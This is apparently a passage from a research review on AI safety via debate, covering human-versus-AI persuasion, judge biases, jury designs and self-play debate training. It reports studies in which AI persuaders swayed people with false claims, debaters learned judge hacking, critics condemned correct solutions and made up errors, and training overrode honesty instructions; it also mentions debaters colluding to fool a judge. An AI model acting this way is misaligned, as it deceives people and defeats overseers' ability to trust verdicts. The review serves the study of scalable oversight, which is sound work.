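Early debate experiments often used human debaters, but the best recent evidence suggests that a person would not be an even match for an untrusted AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In three of its four studies, the persuader argued for a position on UK policy, and the researchers measured how far the other person's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

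The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. In the fourth study, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

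Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI system did no better than the coached debaters once it was limited to human typing speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds.

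Equal word limits, which Khan and colleagues already imposed, may therefore remove much of the gap between a human and an AI debater. But the evidence comes from one-to-one conversations about opinions, with no opponent and no correct answer, so it can't be converted into a skill gap in Elo points. An expert opponent might expose weaknesses that an ordinary participant overlooks, or might be unable to keep up with the AI.

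The second possibility is worrying because of how the AI systems persuaded people. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted version about 12, and conversations with more claims changed more minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. In a debate without word limits, a human opponent would have to find the false claims and rebut them in messages of about 54 words.

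## Skill and judge leanings that depend on the side argued

Running both debaters on the same weights closes the skill gaps described above, but two copies of one model can still be unequal in a particular debate. One speaks first. One defends a claim the model rates as true while the other defends a claim it rates as false, and one may have to say things that honesty training discouraged. The judge may also have found one answer more plausible before the debate began.

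So far each debater's persuasive skill has been a single number, which makes the skill gap g zero for two copies of the same model. If skill depends on the side argued and the speaking position, g becomes the model's skill at defending the true answer minus its skill at defending the false one, each taken in the position where that side speaks.

Swapping two copies of the same model does not remove an advantage that comes from the claim being defended, because either copy would argue the same way in the same role. Researchers have to change something else, such as who speaks first.

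### Speaking order

In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the opponent's argument before replying and has the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues measured this advantage in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 moral and opinion questions in every pairing, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. An unbiased judge would choose the second speaker in about half of each pairing's 290 sequential debates. The second speaker won significantly more often than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini.

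Some of this advantage may have come from how the debaters got their sides. The first speaker chose a position and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first speaker received a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own view, and models often switched sides to suit it. But the actual judge had no such personality and was told to be objective. Second speakers therefore often had to argue the position that matched the first speaker's own view. If the judge also found that position more plausible, second speakers would have won more often even without the last word.

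Human judges in a newer experiment seemed to favour the first speaker instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story they never saw. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In debates where the researchers added no rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

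If speaking order explained the whole of that last difference, speaking first would be worth about 160 Elo points and being right only about 30. But the experiment can't separate speaking order from the difficulty of the stories, because there were only four stories and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Six AI models that judged the four debates without tricks showed the opposite pattern. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the culprit's accuser spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second.

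Averaging the judge's log-odds over both speaking orders cancels an order effect, whatever its direction, just as swapping sides cancels a skill gap. A simultaneous debate needs only one transcript, which the judge can read in both orders. A sequential debate has to run twice, because the second speaker's replies depend on what the first one said. Giving one speaker a fixed handicap would be riskier, since the direction of the effect may differ between judges.

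### Arguing against one's own belief

A debater may argue better for a claim it believes. Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. They asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. Many are short moral dilemmas. In one, a personal trainer has to decide whether to claim extra certifications when a client asks about them.

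In the simultaneous debates, each of the four models argued both sides of every question against every other model. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the position they believed. In consultancy, they also persuaded the judge more often when they argued their own view. Carro and colleagues define a lie as a statement the speaker disbelieves, so they take these results as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their questions have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether judges reached the truth more often.

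It also can't fully separate the debater's belief from the judge's. Each question had 24 verdicts from simultaneous debates, with different debaters on each side, and on average 84.5% of those verdicts favoured the same position. On the Elo curve, that is a lead of nearly 300 points for one position over the other. The four debaters' overall ratings spanned only about 200 points, so the position affected the verdicts more than who argued for it. On questions like the one about the personal trainer, the debaters and the judge probably agree. Each debater would then win more often when arguing its own view, even if it argued both sides equally well.

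A shared leaning like this can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage differed between models. In the sequential debates it was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and larger for GPT-4o. If the models all held the same beliefs and argued both sides equally well, the advantage should have been about the same for each.

In the same experiment, however, GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, and rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI systems. The models don't seem to have argued half-heartedly for views they rejected. If their arguments were better and still lost, the judge's own opinion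 is a likely cause.

Swapping the debaters or their order doesn't remove a belief effect between two copies of a model, because both copies hold the same belief. Two different models might do better if they hold opposite beliefs with equal conviction. Both then argue sincerely in one debate and insincerely after they swap sides, so the belief effects offset each other in each debate. Using different models brings back a skill gap, but averaging over the swap removes it. This only works on questions where capable models disagree.

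### Reluctance to lie

Some debaters that Khan and colleagues tested conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model trained to be honest may also hedge, leave out misleading arguments it could have made, or lie badly for lack of practice. In each case, the copy defending the right answer gains an advantage that doesn't come from the evidence.

Researchers already write instructions to counter a debater's reluctance to argue its assigned side. Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede. In their later experiment with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they also required each debater to follow a line of reasoning that fitted its side. They feared that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and only word it differently. Such rules can stop a debater from openly giving up, but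 they can't make it try its hardest. Neither experiment measured how many points a debater loses through reluctance.

Suppose that a model debates its own copy and the truthful side leads by 100 Elo points, so the judge is right 64% of the time. If 40 of those points come from the evidence and 60 from the model's reluctance to lie, an experimenter couldn't separate the two from the result and would report a truth advantage of 100 points. If training then removes the reluctance, the lead falls to 40 points and the judge's accuracy to 56%, even though the debaters are still perfectly matched and the evidence hasn't changed.

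The model is reluctant to argue against what it believes, so on a question it gets wrong, the copy defending the truth is the reluctant one. With the same 40 points of evidence, the truthful side is then 20 points behind, and the judge is right 47% of the time. Removing the reluctance would raise accuracy on these questions to 56%.

Overall, then, the value of reluctance depends on how often the model is right:

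| Share of questions on which the model's belief is correct | Accuracy with reluctance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 56% |
| 80% | 61% | 56% |
| 50% | 56% | 56% |

A model's reluctance to argue for answers it rejects only passes its own opinion on to the judge, and inefficiently. If the model is right about 80% of questions and honest enough to argue badly for answers it rejects, a developer could ask it directly and get 80% accuracy instead of the 61% from debate. Debate is meant for cases in which the developer can't rely on that honesty, and in those cases the 60 points may not exist.

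One way to estimate reluctance is to compare the truthful side's lead on questions the model gets right with its lead on questions the model gets wrong. In the example, these leads are 100 and −20 points. Half their sum, 40, is the contribution of the evidence, and half their difference, 60, is the contribution of reluctance. This assumes that the evidence favours the truth equally strongly in both groups. Models probably make more mistakes where the evidence is weaker or misleading, so the estimate is likely to exaggerate reluctance. It also counts any honest belief effect as reluctance, since both depend on what the model believes.

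Swapping doesn't remove this effect either, because two copies of a model are equally reluctant to defend the same false answer in either speaking position. With two different models, averaging over both assignments still leaves the average of their reluctance.

### Judges who start with an opinion

Now suppose the debaters are the same as before but the judge leans 150 points towards the false answer. A truth advantage of 100 points becomes a deficit of 50, and the judge's accuracy drops from 64% to 43%. If training has also removed the debaters' reluctance to lie, accuracy drops to about one in three.

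| Situation | Evidence | Reluctance | Judge's leaning | Truthful side's lead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| Reluctance trained away | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 56% |
| Judge leans against the truth | 40 | 60 | −150 | −50 | 43% |
| Both | 40 | 0 | −150 | −110 | 35% |

The truthful side can trail by this much. For each detective story, Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. In a story about a missing briefcase, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts were right, which puts the truthful side about 155 points behind. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the judges' leaning from the effects of misleading evidence and of the innocent suspect's accuser speaking first.

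Swapping the debaters or the speaking order doesn't remove a judge's leaning towards one answer, so the arguments have to overcome it. Carro and colleagues tested whether arguments can do this, using two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again.

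Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. So people can move away from a mistaken view when two equally skilled debaters argue about it.

In Elo terms, these judges started about 60 points toward the wrong answer and ended about 50 points toward the right one, so the debate moved them by roughly 115 points. If their initial leaning still counted in full, the final verdicts showed only about half of the arguments' effect. The conversion is rough because each percentage averages over people who started with opposite beliefs.

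Weaker AI judges showed no consistent gain. The table compares five of them with and without a belief that the researchers wrote into their instructions. The belief was correct in half the cases and false in the rest.

| Judge | No added belief: before → after debate | Added belief: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
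| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2 improved without an added belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with one. A much smaller judge, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an added belief. The larger judges probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little, as on the closed tasks of 2024. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate also helps less when it has to overturn a belief.

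The overall figures combine changes in opposite directions. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when its added belief was correct, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the correct belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one.

The difference model explains why. A persuasive consultant can pull a misinformed judge towards the truth or a well-informed judge away from it. In a debate between equals, the debaters' pulls cancel, so the verdict depends on the judge's leaning. This removes the persuasion that might have corrected a stubborn judge. If the two added beliefs pull equally hard in opposite directions, Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts after the debates correspond to a leaning of about 440 points and a truth advantage of only about 20.

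The judge had instructions to answer authentically from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the reasons were strong enough. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept a false belief may have been following the first half of these instructions, so these figures may be weak evidence of how a model treats its own beliefs.

### Rhetoric aimed at the judge's biases

Judges can also lean towards a way of arguing. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches in each detective debate to exploit a particular bias. Some versions used anchoring, people's tendency to stick with what they heard first, by building the later arguments around the opening facts. Others were longer than necessary, used professional-sounding jargon, or repeated a logical fallacy. They applied each technique to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser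 in others.

The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is equivalent to an Elo advantage of about 64 points. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points, but none was statistically significant alone.

Of the coded written explanations, 196 came from judges of manipulated debates, and 121 of those judges (62%) had sided with the debater using the technique. Writing an explanation was optional, but among all 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, the share was about 59%. If the technique had no effect, the share should have been close to 50%, because the debater using it spoke first in half of the cases.

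Using a technique seemed to help only the second speaker. Judges chose the first speaker 71% of the time when neither side used a technique, 67% when the first speaker used one, and 50% when the second speaker did. This pattern may be due to chance, since there were only 72 judges in the debates without a technique.

The debates were also unusually manipulative, because Liu and colleagues tested each one on six AI models and kept it only if at least one moved towards the side with the technique and none moved away. They rewrote any that failed until it passed. This resembles best-of-N selection with model judges as a proxy for people, and the study shows that rhetoric selected for its effect on models can sway people too.

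This is a real weakness in human judges, but it isn't evidence against cancellation. Only one side ever used a technique, so the experiment measured the effect of a skill gap. If both debaters padded their arguments equally, the 64 points might cancel. They would remain only if a technique worked better for one answer than for the other, or if one side was more willing to use it. For example, a model trained for honesty might refuse to use a fallacy for either answer, or use one only when it believes the conclusion. Debates in which both sides used the technique would settle this, but Liu and colleagues didn't run any.

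The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), because the manipulated side was right about as often as it was wrong, and discounting an argument for its style removes good conclusions along with bad ones.

Even judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half of the time. But Carro and colleagues found that confident judges did better on their science questions, with accuracy of 61% for all judges and 75% for those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer who plans to keep only confident verdicts would therefore have to check that accuracy rises with confidence on the kind of question being judged.

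### Diverse juries

Voudouris, Witte and colleagues argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that several judges with different leanings might do better than a single judge who leans the wrong way. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper warns that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and proposes diverse juries as a possible defence.

The jury needs to be diverse because adding jurors who share a leaning against the truth can make the majority wrong more often. Using the earlier numbers, suppose each juror would be right 64% of the time, jurors make their random errors independently, and the majority decides. A jury of three is then right 70% of the time and a jury of seven 78%. But if every juror leans 150 points against the truth, each is right only 43% of the time, a jury of three 39%, and a jury of seven 35%.

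If one of three jurors leans 150 points against the truth, one is neutral, and one leans 150 points towards it, their majority is right 69% of the time, almost as often as three neutral jurors. Real juries will gain less because all the jurors read the same debate, so if the truthful debater misses the decisive evidence, every juror misses it too.

Among the several kinds of panel Carro and colleagues tested, groups of human judges deciding by vote went from 43.1% accuracy before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised those figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. Individual judges from the same pool were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate and the vote added little. Three independent judges with that individual accuracy would have reached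 about 67% by simple majority.

Letting people discuss the debate did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. When individuals discussed the debate with two AI models instead, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI panels, and increasing their size from three to seven made no clear difference. But the design left little room for improvement, because the researchers gave each judge a correct or a false belief, and in half of the panels the majority had the false one. Voting could be right much more than half of the time only if the debates changed judges' minds or confident minorities outweighed the majority. The result matches the calculation for a shared leaning, but it is weak evidence about juries whose leanings differ.

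Diversity did seem to help when AI judges discussed the case. In seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels started out more accurate, however. They also varied in both model and persona, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they didn't test voting in mixed panels, which is the simplest version of the jury proposal.

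Discussion among the copies also favored the false side. In three-judge panels of copies, judges who held the minority view after a debate gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, the truth had the advantage, with figures of 18.7% and 25.8%. The copies shared both weights and instructions, apart from their added beliefs. The false side's advantage among them may mean that the false statements were more persuasive, or that the judges held the false beliefs more firmly even though the researchers had added true and false beliefs in the same way.

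The researchers also wrote the statements for these tests in advance. The tests therefore measure how a jury does on an average question, whereas Voudouris and colleagues argue that what matters is how it does on the worst claims a debater could find. Jurors whose leanings cancel out on most topics may still share a mistake on a few, and a debater who can choose its own claims has a reason to look for those topics.

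## Whether self-play training keeps debaters matched

Most of the debaters described so far were fixed models. Training repeatedly changes a debater, so two that start out equally skilled could become mismatched. Self-play is meant to prevent this by having the model always argue against its own current version.

### One set of weights on both sides

Suppose a model writes both sides of a debate, and the judge gives one side a reward r and the other 1 − r. Training then makes the better-rewarded arguments more likely on each side. Both updates change the same weights, so if the model learns to find better quotations while defending one answer, it can use that skill when it defends the other. General persuasive skill therefore stays equal between the two sides at every step, however much the model gains.

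The two debaters' rewards always add up to one, so optimising their total would not change the model. Self-play works because each side's update is computed with the opponent held fixed. The update makes the model slightly better at beating its current opponent, which is the model itself, so its next opponent is slightly better too.

The constant total of the two debaters' rewards also discourages the copies from cooperating. Kenton and colleagues concede that two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with a model that doesn't collude and then train it in a game where each side loses reward by holding back.

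One set of weights suits both sides when they have the same task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a chess program can play either colour if it swaps the two players' pieces in its description of the board. A debate with assigned answers and simultaneous statements works the same way, because swapping the answers in the instructions turns one side's task into the other's.

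A proposer and a critic have different tasks, and the critic reads the solution before it has to write anything. Let R be the advantage, in Elo points, that the critic gets from its role. General skill still cancels, but R doesn't:

correct solution: the proposer wins with probability F(d − R)

wrong solution: the critic wins with probability F(d + R)

The table assumes that the truth is worth 200 points and that three quarters of the solutions are correct.

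| Critic's role advantage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Judge accuracy | Proposer's gain from being correct (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 52 |
| 200 | 50% | 91% | 60% | 41 |
| 400 | 24% | 97% | 42% | 21 |
| 600 | 9% | 99% | 32% | 8 |

The last column shows how much more often the proposer wins with a correct solution than with a wrong one. The model learns to solve problems from this difference. With a role advantage of 400 points, the judge is wrong more often than right, but the proposer still gains by being correct.

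### Early training with assigned answers

Researchers at Anthropic trained debaters through self-play in 2023, starting from versions of Claude 2. The questions, from the QuALITY dataset, were about stories that only the debaters could read. Each side wrote one statement without seeing the other's. The judge, also a language model, scored both answers. The higher-scoring side gained the difference between the scores as a reward, and the other side lost the same amount.

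Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, but judges were not clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Training the judge on correct answers helped more. Its average accuracy across all the debaters rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67% despite training on the same questions. When different versions of the debater met, accuracy depended heavily on which side the stronger one argued.

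A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al.) reported a gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. The training used no correct answers.

The researchers had the model debate itself and picked one side to learn from. Whenever that side spoke, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over all the branches that followed from the speech. Training then favoured the speech with the higher reward, more strongly if the difference was large. Since both speeches defended the same answer, neither had an easier side to argue. The researchers repeated this for both answers to 1,252 questions.

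The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate when the trained debater debated itself than when the starting version debated itself (p < 10⁻⁶).

As a rough estimate, these figures suggest that most of the new skill cancelled. A win rate of 82.5% is a lead of about 270 Elo points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would fit the average of 77% across all versions, the advantage of defending the correct answer grew by only about 40 points. The model would then have improved by about 290 points at defending correct answers and 250 at defending wrong ones, leaving a small net gain for the truth.

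Better evidence may account for the remainder, because the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version did. Its skills also worked on another judge. Arnesen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the debaters' win rates under their own judge and under an untrained GPT-4o. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, so more of their persuasive skill seems to have been specific to the judge they trained against.

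### A proposer and a critic in one model

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose which answer to defend, because it can't rely on anyone to assign it the correct one after training. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles. It solves a competition maths problem as the proposer, then reads the solution as the critic and argues that it is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Each role's score is its share of the votes, so if six votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

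The judge never changes during training and solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress, but not to reward either player.

Both roles are trained together, with one turn chosen at random. If the critic's turn is chosen, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. If the proposer's turn is chosen, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each. The judge scores every solution and critique pair, but only the text written in the chosen turn is used to update the weights. About half of each batch therefore trains the proposer and the other half trains the critic.

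The researchers compared this with training on the judge's verdicts alone, without a critic, and with training on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with a critic levelled off and stayed high later in training. Without one, it peaked early and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, so a developer with no answer key couldn't tell when to stop training and couldn't count on getting the 72.6%.

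Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. The model learned to add text that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The correlation held up for much longer when there was a critic.

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is too confident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled only three runs without a critic and four with one, and had a single run with correct answers. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. Slower training may have delayed some of the hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher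 peak.

### Word limits as a handicap

The critic had an advantage in this game even though both players had the same weights. The judge tended to favour long critiques, so the critic won almost every debate in the early runs described above, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that survives any attack.

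The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

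A word limit works like the handicap that Irving and colleagues suggested for uneven debates, but it can reduce the truth advantage as well as the critic's role advantage, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Suppose a limit removes a role advantage of 400 points but also lowers the truth advantage from 200 points to 150. In the earlier example, the judge's accuracy would still rise from 42% to 70%. The limit would do harm if the errors too subtle to explain within it were the ones that mattered most, and an average over maths problems wouldn't reveal that.

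Giving the proposer a rebuttal is another way to balance the players, but it takes the last word away from the critic. It brought no benefit with the standard judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words, a rebuttal made its verdicts more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But the critic made up errors, and the proposer responded with more aggressive language rather than improving its mathematics.

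Developers could also slow down whichever player is ahead. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a model that writes chords against a second network that learns to distinguish the model's music from real music. The researchers stop updating the second network when it becomes too strong and resume once the first has caught up. This is easy when the networks are separate, but if they share weights, pausing the critic's training doesn't freeze its skill, because updates for the proposer still change it.

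Separate weights would let each role specialise, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that learning one role interfered with learning the other. But two networks need twice the memory, and nothing keeps their general skill equal. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One copy, the prover, broke a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gave each smaller claim a probability of being true, and the prover chose which one to examine next. A stronger model checked the last claim in the chain.

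In theory, honest provers do well in this game, but the models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The two roles also learned differently. The estimator trained on the stronger model's answers in every round, while the prover learned from rewards in every fifth round. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is not simply a matter of scale. But a model this small may be unable to play either role well, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger models.

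### What the reward did to honesty

By default, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and to put the truth before winning. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved the same way when they instead asked it for the strongest evidence against the solution, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

The critic had lost the reluctance discussed earlier, but the judge stayed about as reliable. Either that reluctance had contributed little to the truth advantage, or sharper criticism of wrong solutions made up for losing it.

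The reward also overrode dishonest instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, since the model was only following a bad instruction. A model that had learned a tendency to deceive might not change so easily.

A further experiment suggests that the judge limits how much a critic gains from being right. The researchers trained only the critic, on solutions from a fixed model, and based its reward on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore be able to identify a wrong solution and still fail to persuade the judge, possibly because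 arguments rarely change the judge's verdict or because its verdicts are noisy.

### Steady win rates and cycles

In a symmetric game, a model that plays itself wins half the time, whether or not it is improving. A proposer's win rate can settle at some other value, but a steady rate may mean either that learning has stopped or that both roles are still improving at the same pace.

The model could also be cycling through strategies without improving. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats the versions before that. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always counters its previous version's strategy switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning each time without getting any better.

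According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players can see everything, such as chess, but it can cycle in games with hidden information. Debaters who write simultaneously or reason in private are playing a game with hidden information.

The difference model can't represent a cycle. If version 2 leads version 1 by 100 points and version 3 leads version 2 by 100 points, version 3 must lead version 1 by 200, even if version 1 usually beats it. Fitting Elo ratings to the results of such a cycle gives the versions similar ratings, which makes them look equally matched.

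One remedy is to train against a random mixture of all earlier versions, so that the model keeps its ability to beat them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that this wastes many games on weak opponents. A refinement favours opponents of similar strength by weighting each one by x(1 − x), where x is the model's chance of beating it. The same product determined how much a small gain in persuasive skill helps. In debate, training against older versions brings back the skill gap that self-play was meant to remove, so some of the verdicts used for training would depend more on skill than on truth.

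Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to find out whether learning had stopped. They saved versions of the model throughout a run with a 100-word limit, then tested each proposer against the critic from the same point in training and the critics from 5% of the run earlier and later. If later proposers do better against the same critic, the proposer must have been learning.

Proposers improved in this way until about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy also levelled off. Critics improved for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither role gained consistently on neighbouring versions, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. A model that was still cycling should have kept beating its recent opponents, so this is reasonable evidence that it had settled. But comparing neighbouring versions can't show whether late versions had lost the ability to counter early tactics. Testing that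 would require debates between versions from opposite ends of the run.

Arnesen and colleagues did compare versions that far apart, because they had every saved version of their debater debate every other one. The first version won 31% of its debates against the rest, and the last won 67%. But their training was much shorter, which gave a cycle less time to develop.

### Better solutions from a hacked judge

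A smaller experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used the same two roles with a much looser length limit. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was the far weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were the harder ones in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The share of correct solutions rose throughout training and ended between the shares reached by training on the judge's verdicts alone and by training on correct answers.

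The judge got worse at the same time. In the four-turn version, its accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution forcefully, even correct ones, and it also had the last word. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, took longer to decline but showed the same trend.

Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because training works as long as the judge favors correct solutions slightly over wrong ones. In the earlier table, when the critic has a role advantage of 600 points, the judge accepts 9% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. Most verdicts on correct solutions are wrong, but a correct solution is still about nine times as likely to win as a wrong one. The researchers compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so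 a solution that lost less badly than the others still counted as a success.

Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest critic in principle, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training, and the critic is there to make that answer as robust as possible. A hacked judge would be a much bigger problem for a developer who wanted to rely on the judge's verdicts. Even if the debates are used only for training, the incentive to be correct shrinks as the critic's advantage grows, and noise in the judge's votes can eventually drown it out.

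Kenton and colleagues accept that the solutions improved but criticise the set-up. The Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited its responses to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Some of the gain may have come from learning to fit solutions within that limit. The researchers also used only one random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

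The critic had the same cap, which may be why accuracy kept rising here but collapsed in DeepMind's early runs, where critiques could grow without limit.

### Fixed and trained critics

If the critic causes most of the problems, developers might prefer not to train it. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether training the critic adds anything, using best-of-N as a substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

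The pool of texts lets researchers adjust each player's strength separately. They first work out how a solution scores against a critic that draws m critiques and uses the most damaging one. They then work out which solution a proposer would choose if it drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest score. If the pool has N solutions ranked from worst to best, the chance of choosing the one with rank k is:

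(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the proposer chooses the top solution 18% of the time. Setting n to 1 gives an average solution, and setting m to 1 gives an average critique.

On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection of solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an average critic removed this effect. Choosing the best of ten critiques, or the best rebuttals, then made no detectable difference to accuracy. An average critic also reduced judge hacking on formal proofs, although a rebuttal round lowered accuracy there. On visual puzzles, stronger selection of solutions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Choosing stronger critiques or rebuttals made almost no difference on proofs or puzzles either.

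Cancellation could explain this. Suppose that choosing among ten critiques makes the critic more persuasive by the same amount against every solution. Every solution's score then drops equally, so the ranking and the proposer's choice stay the same. A stronger critic improves the choice only if it lowers the scores of wrong solutions more than those of correct ones.

Results on individual questions fit this account. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic improved accuracy, mainly because it was more likely to produce a specific input that made a wrong program fail. On one problem, where even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, a stronger critic reduced accuracy.

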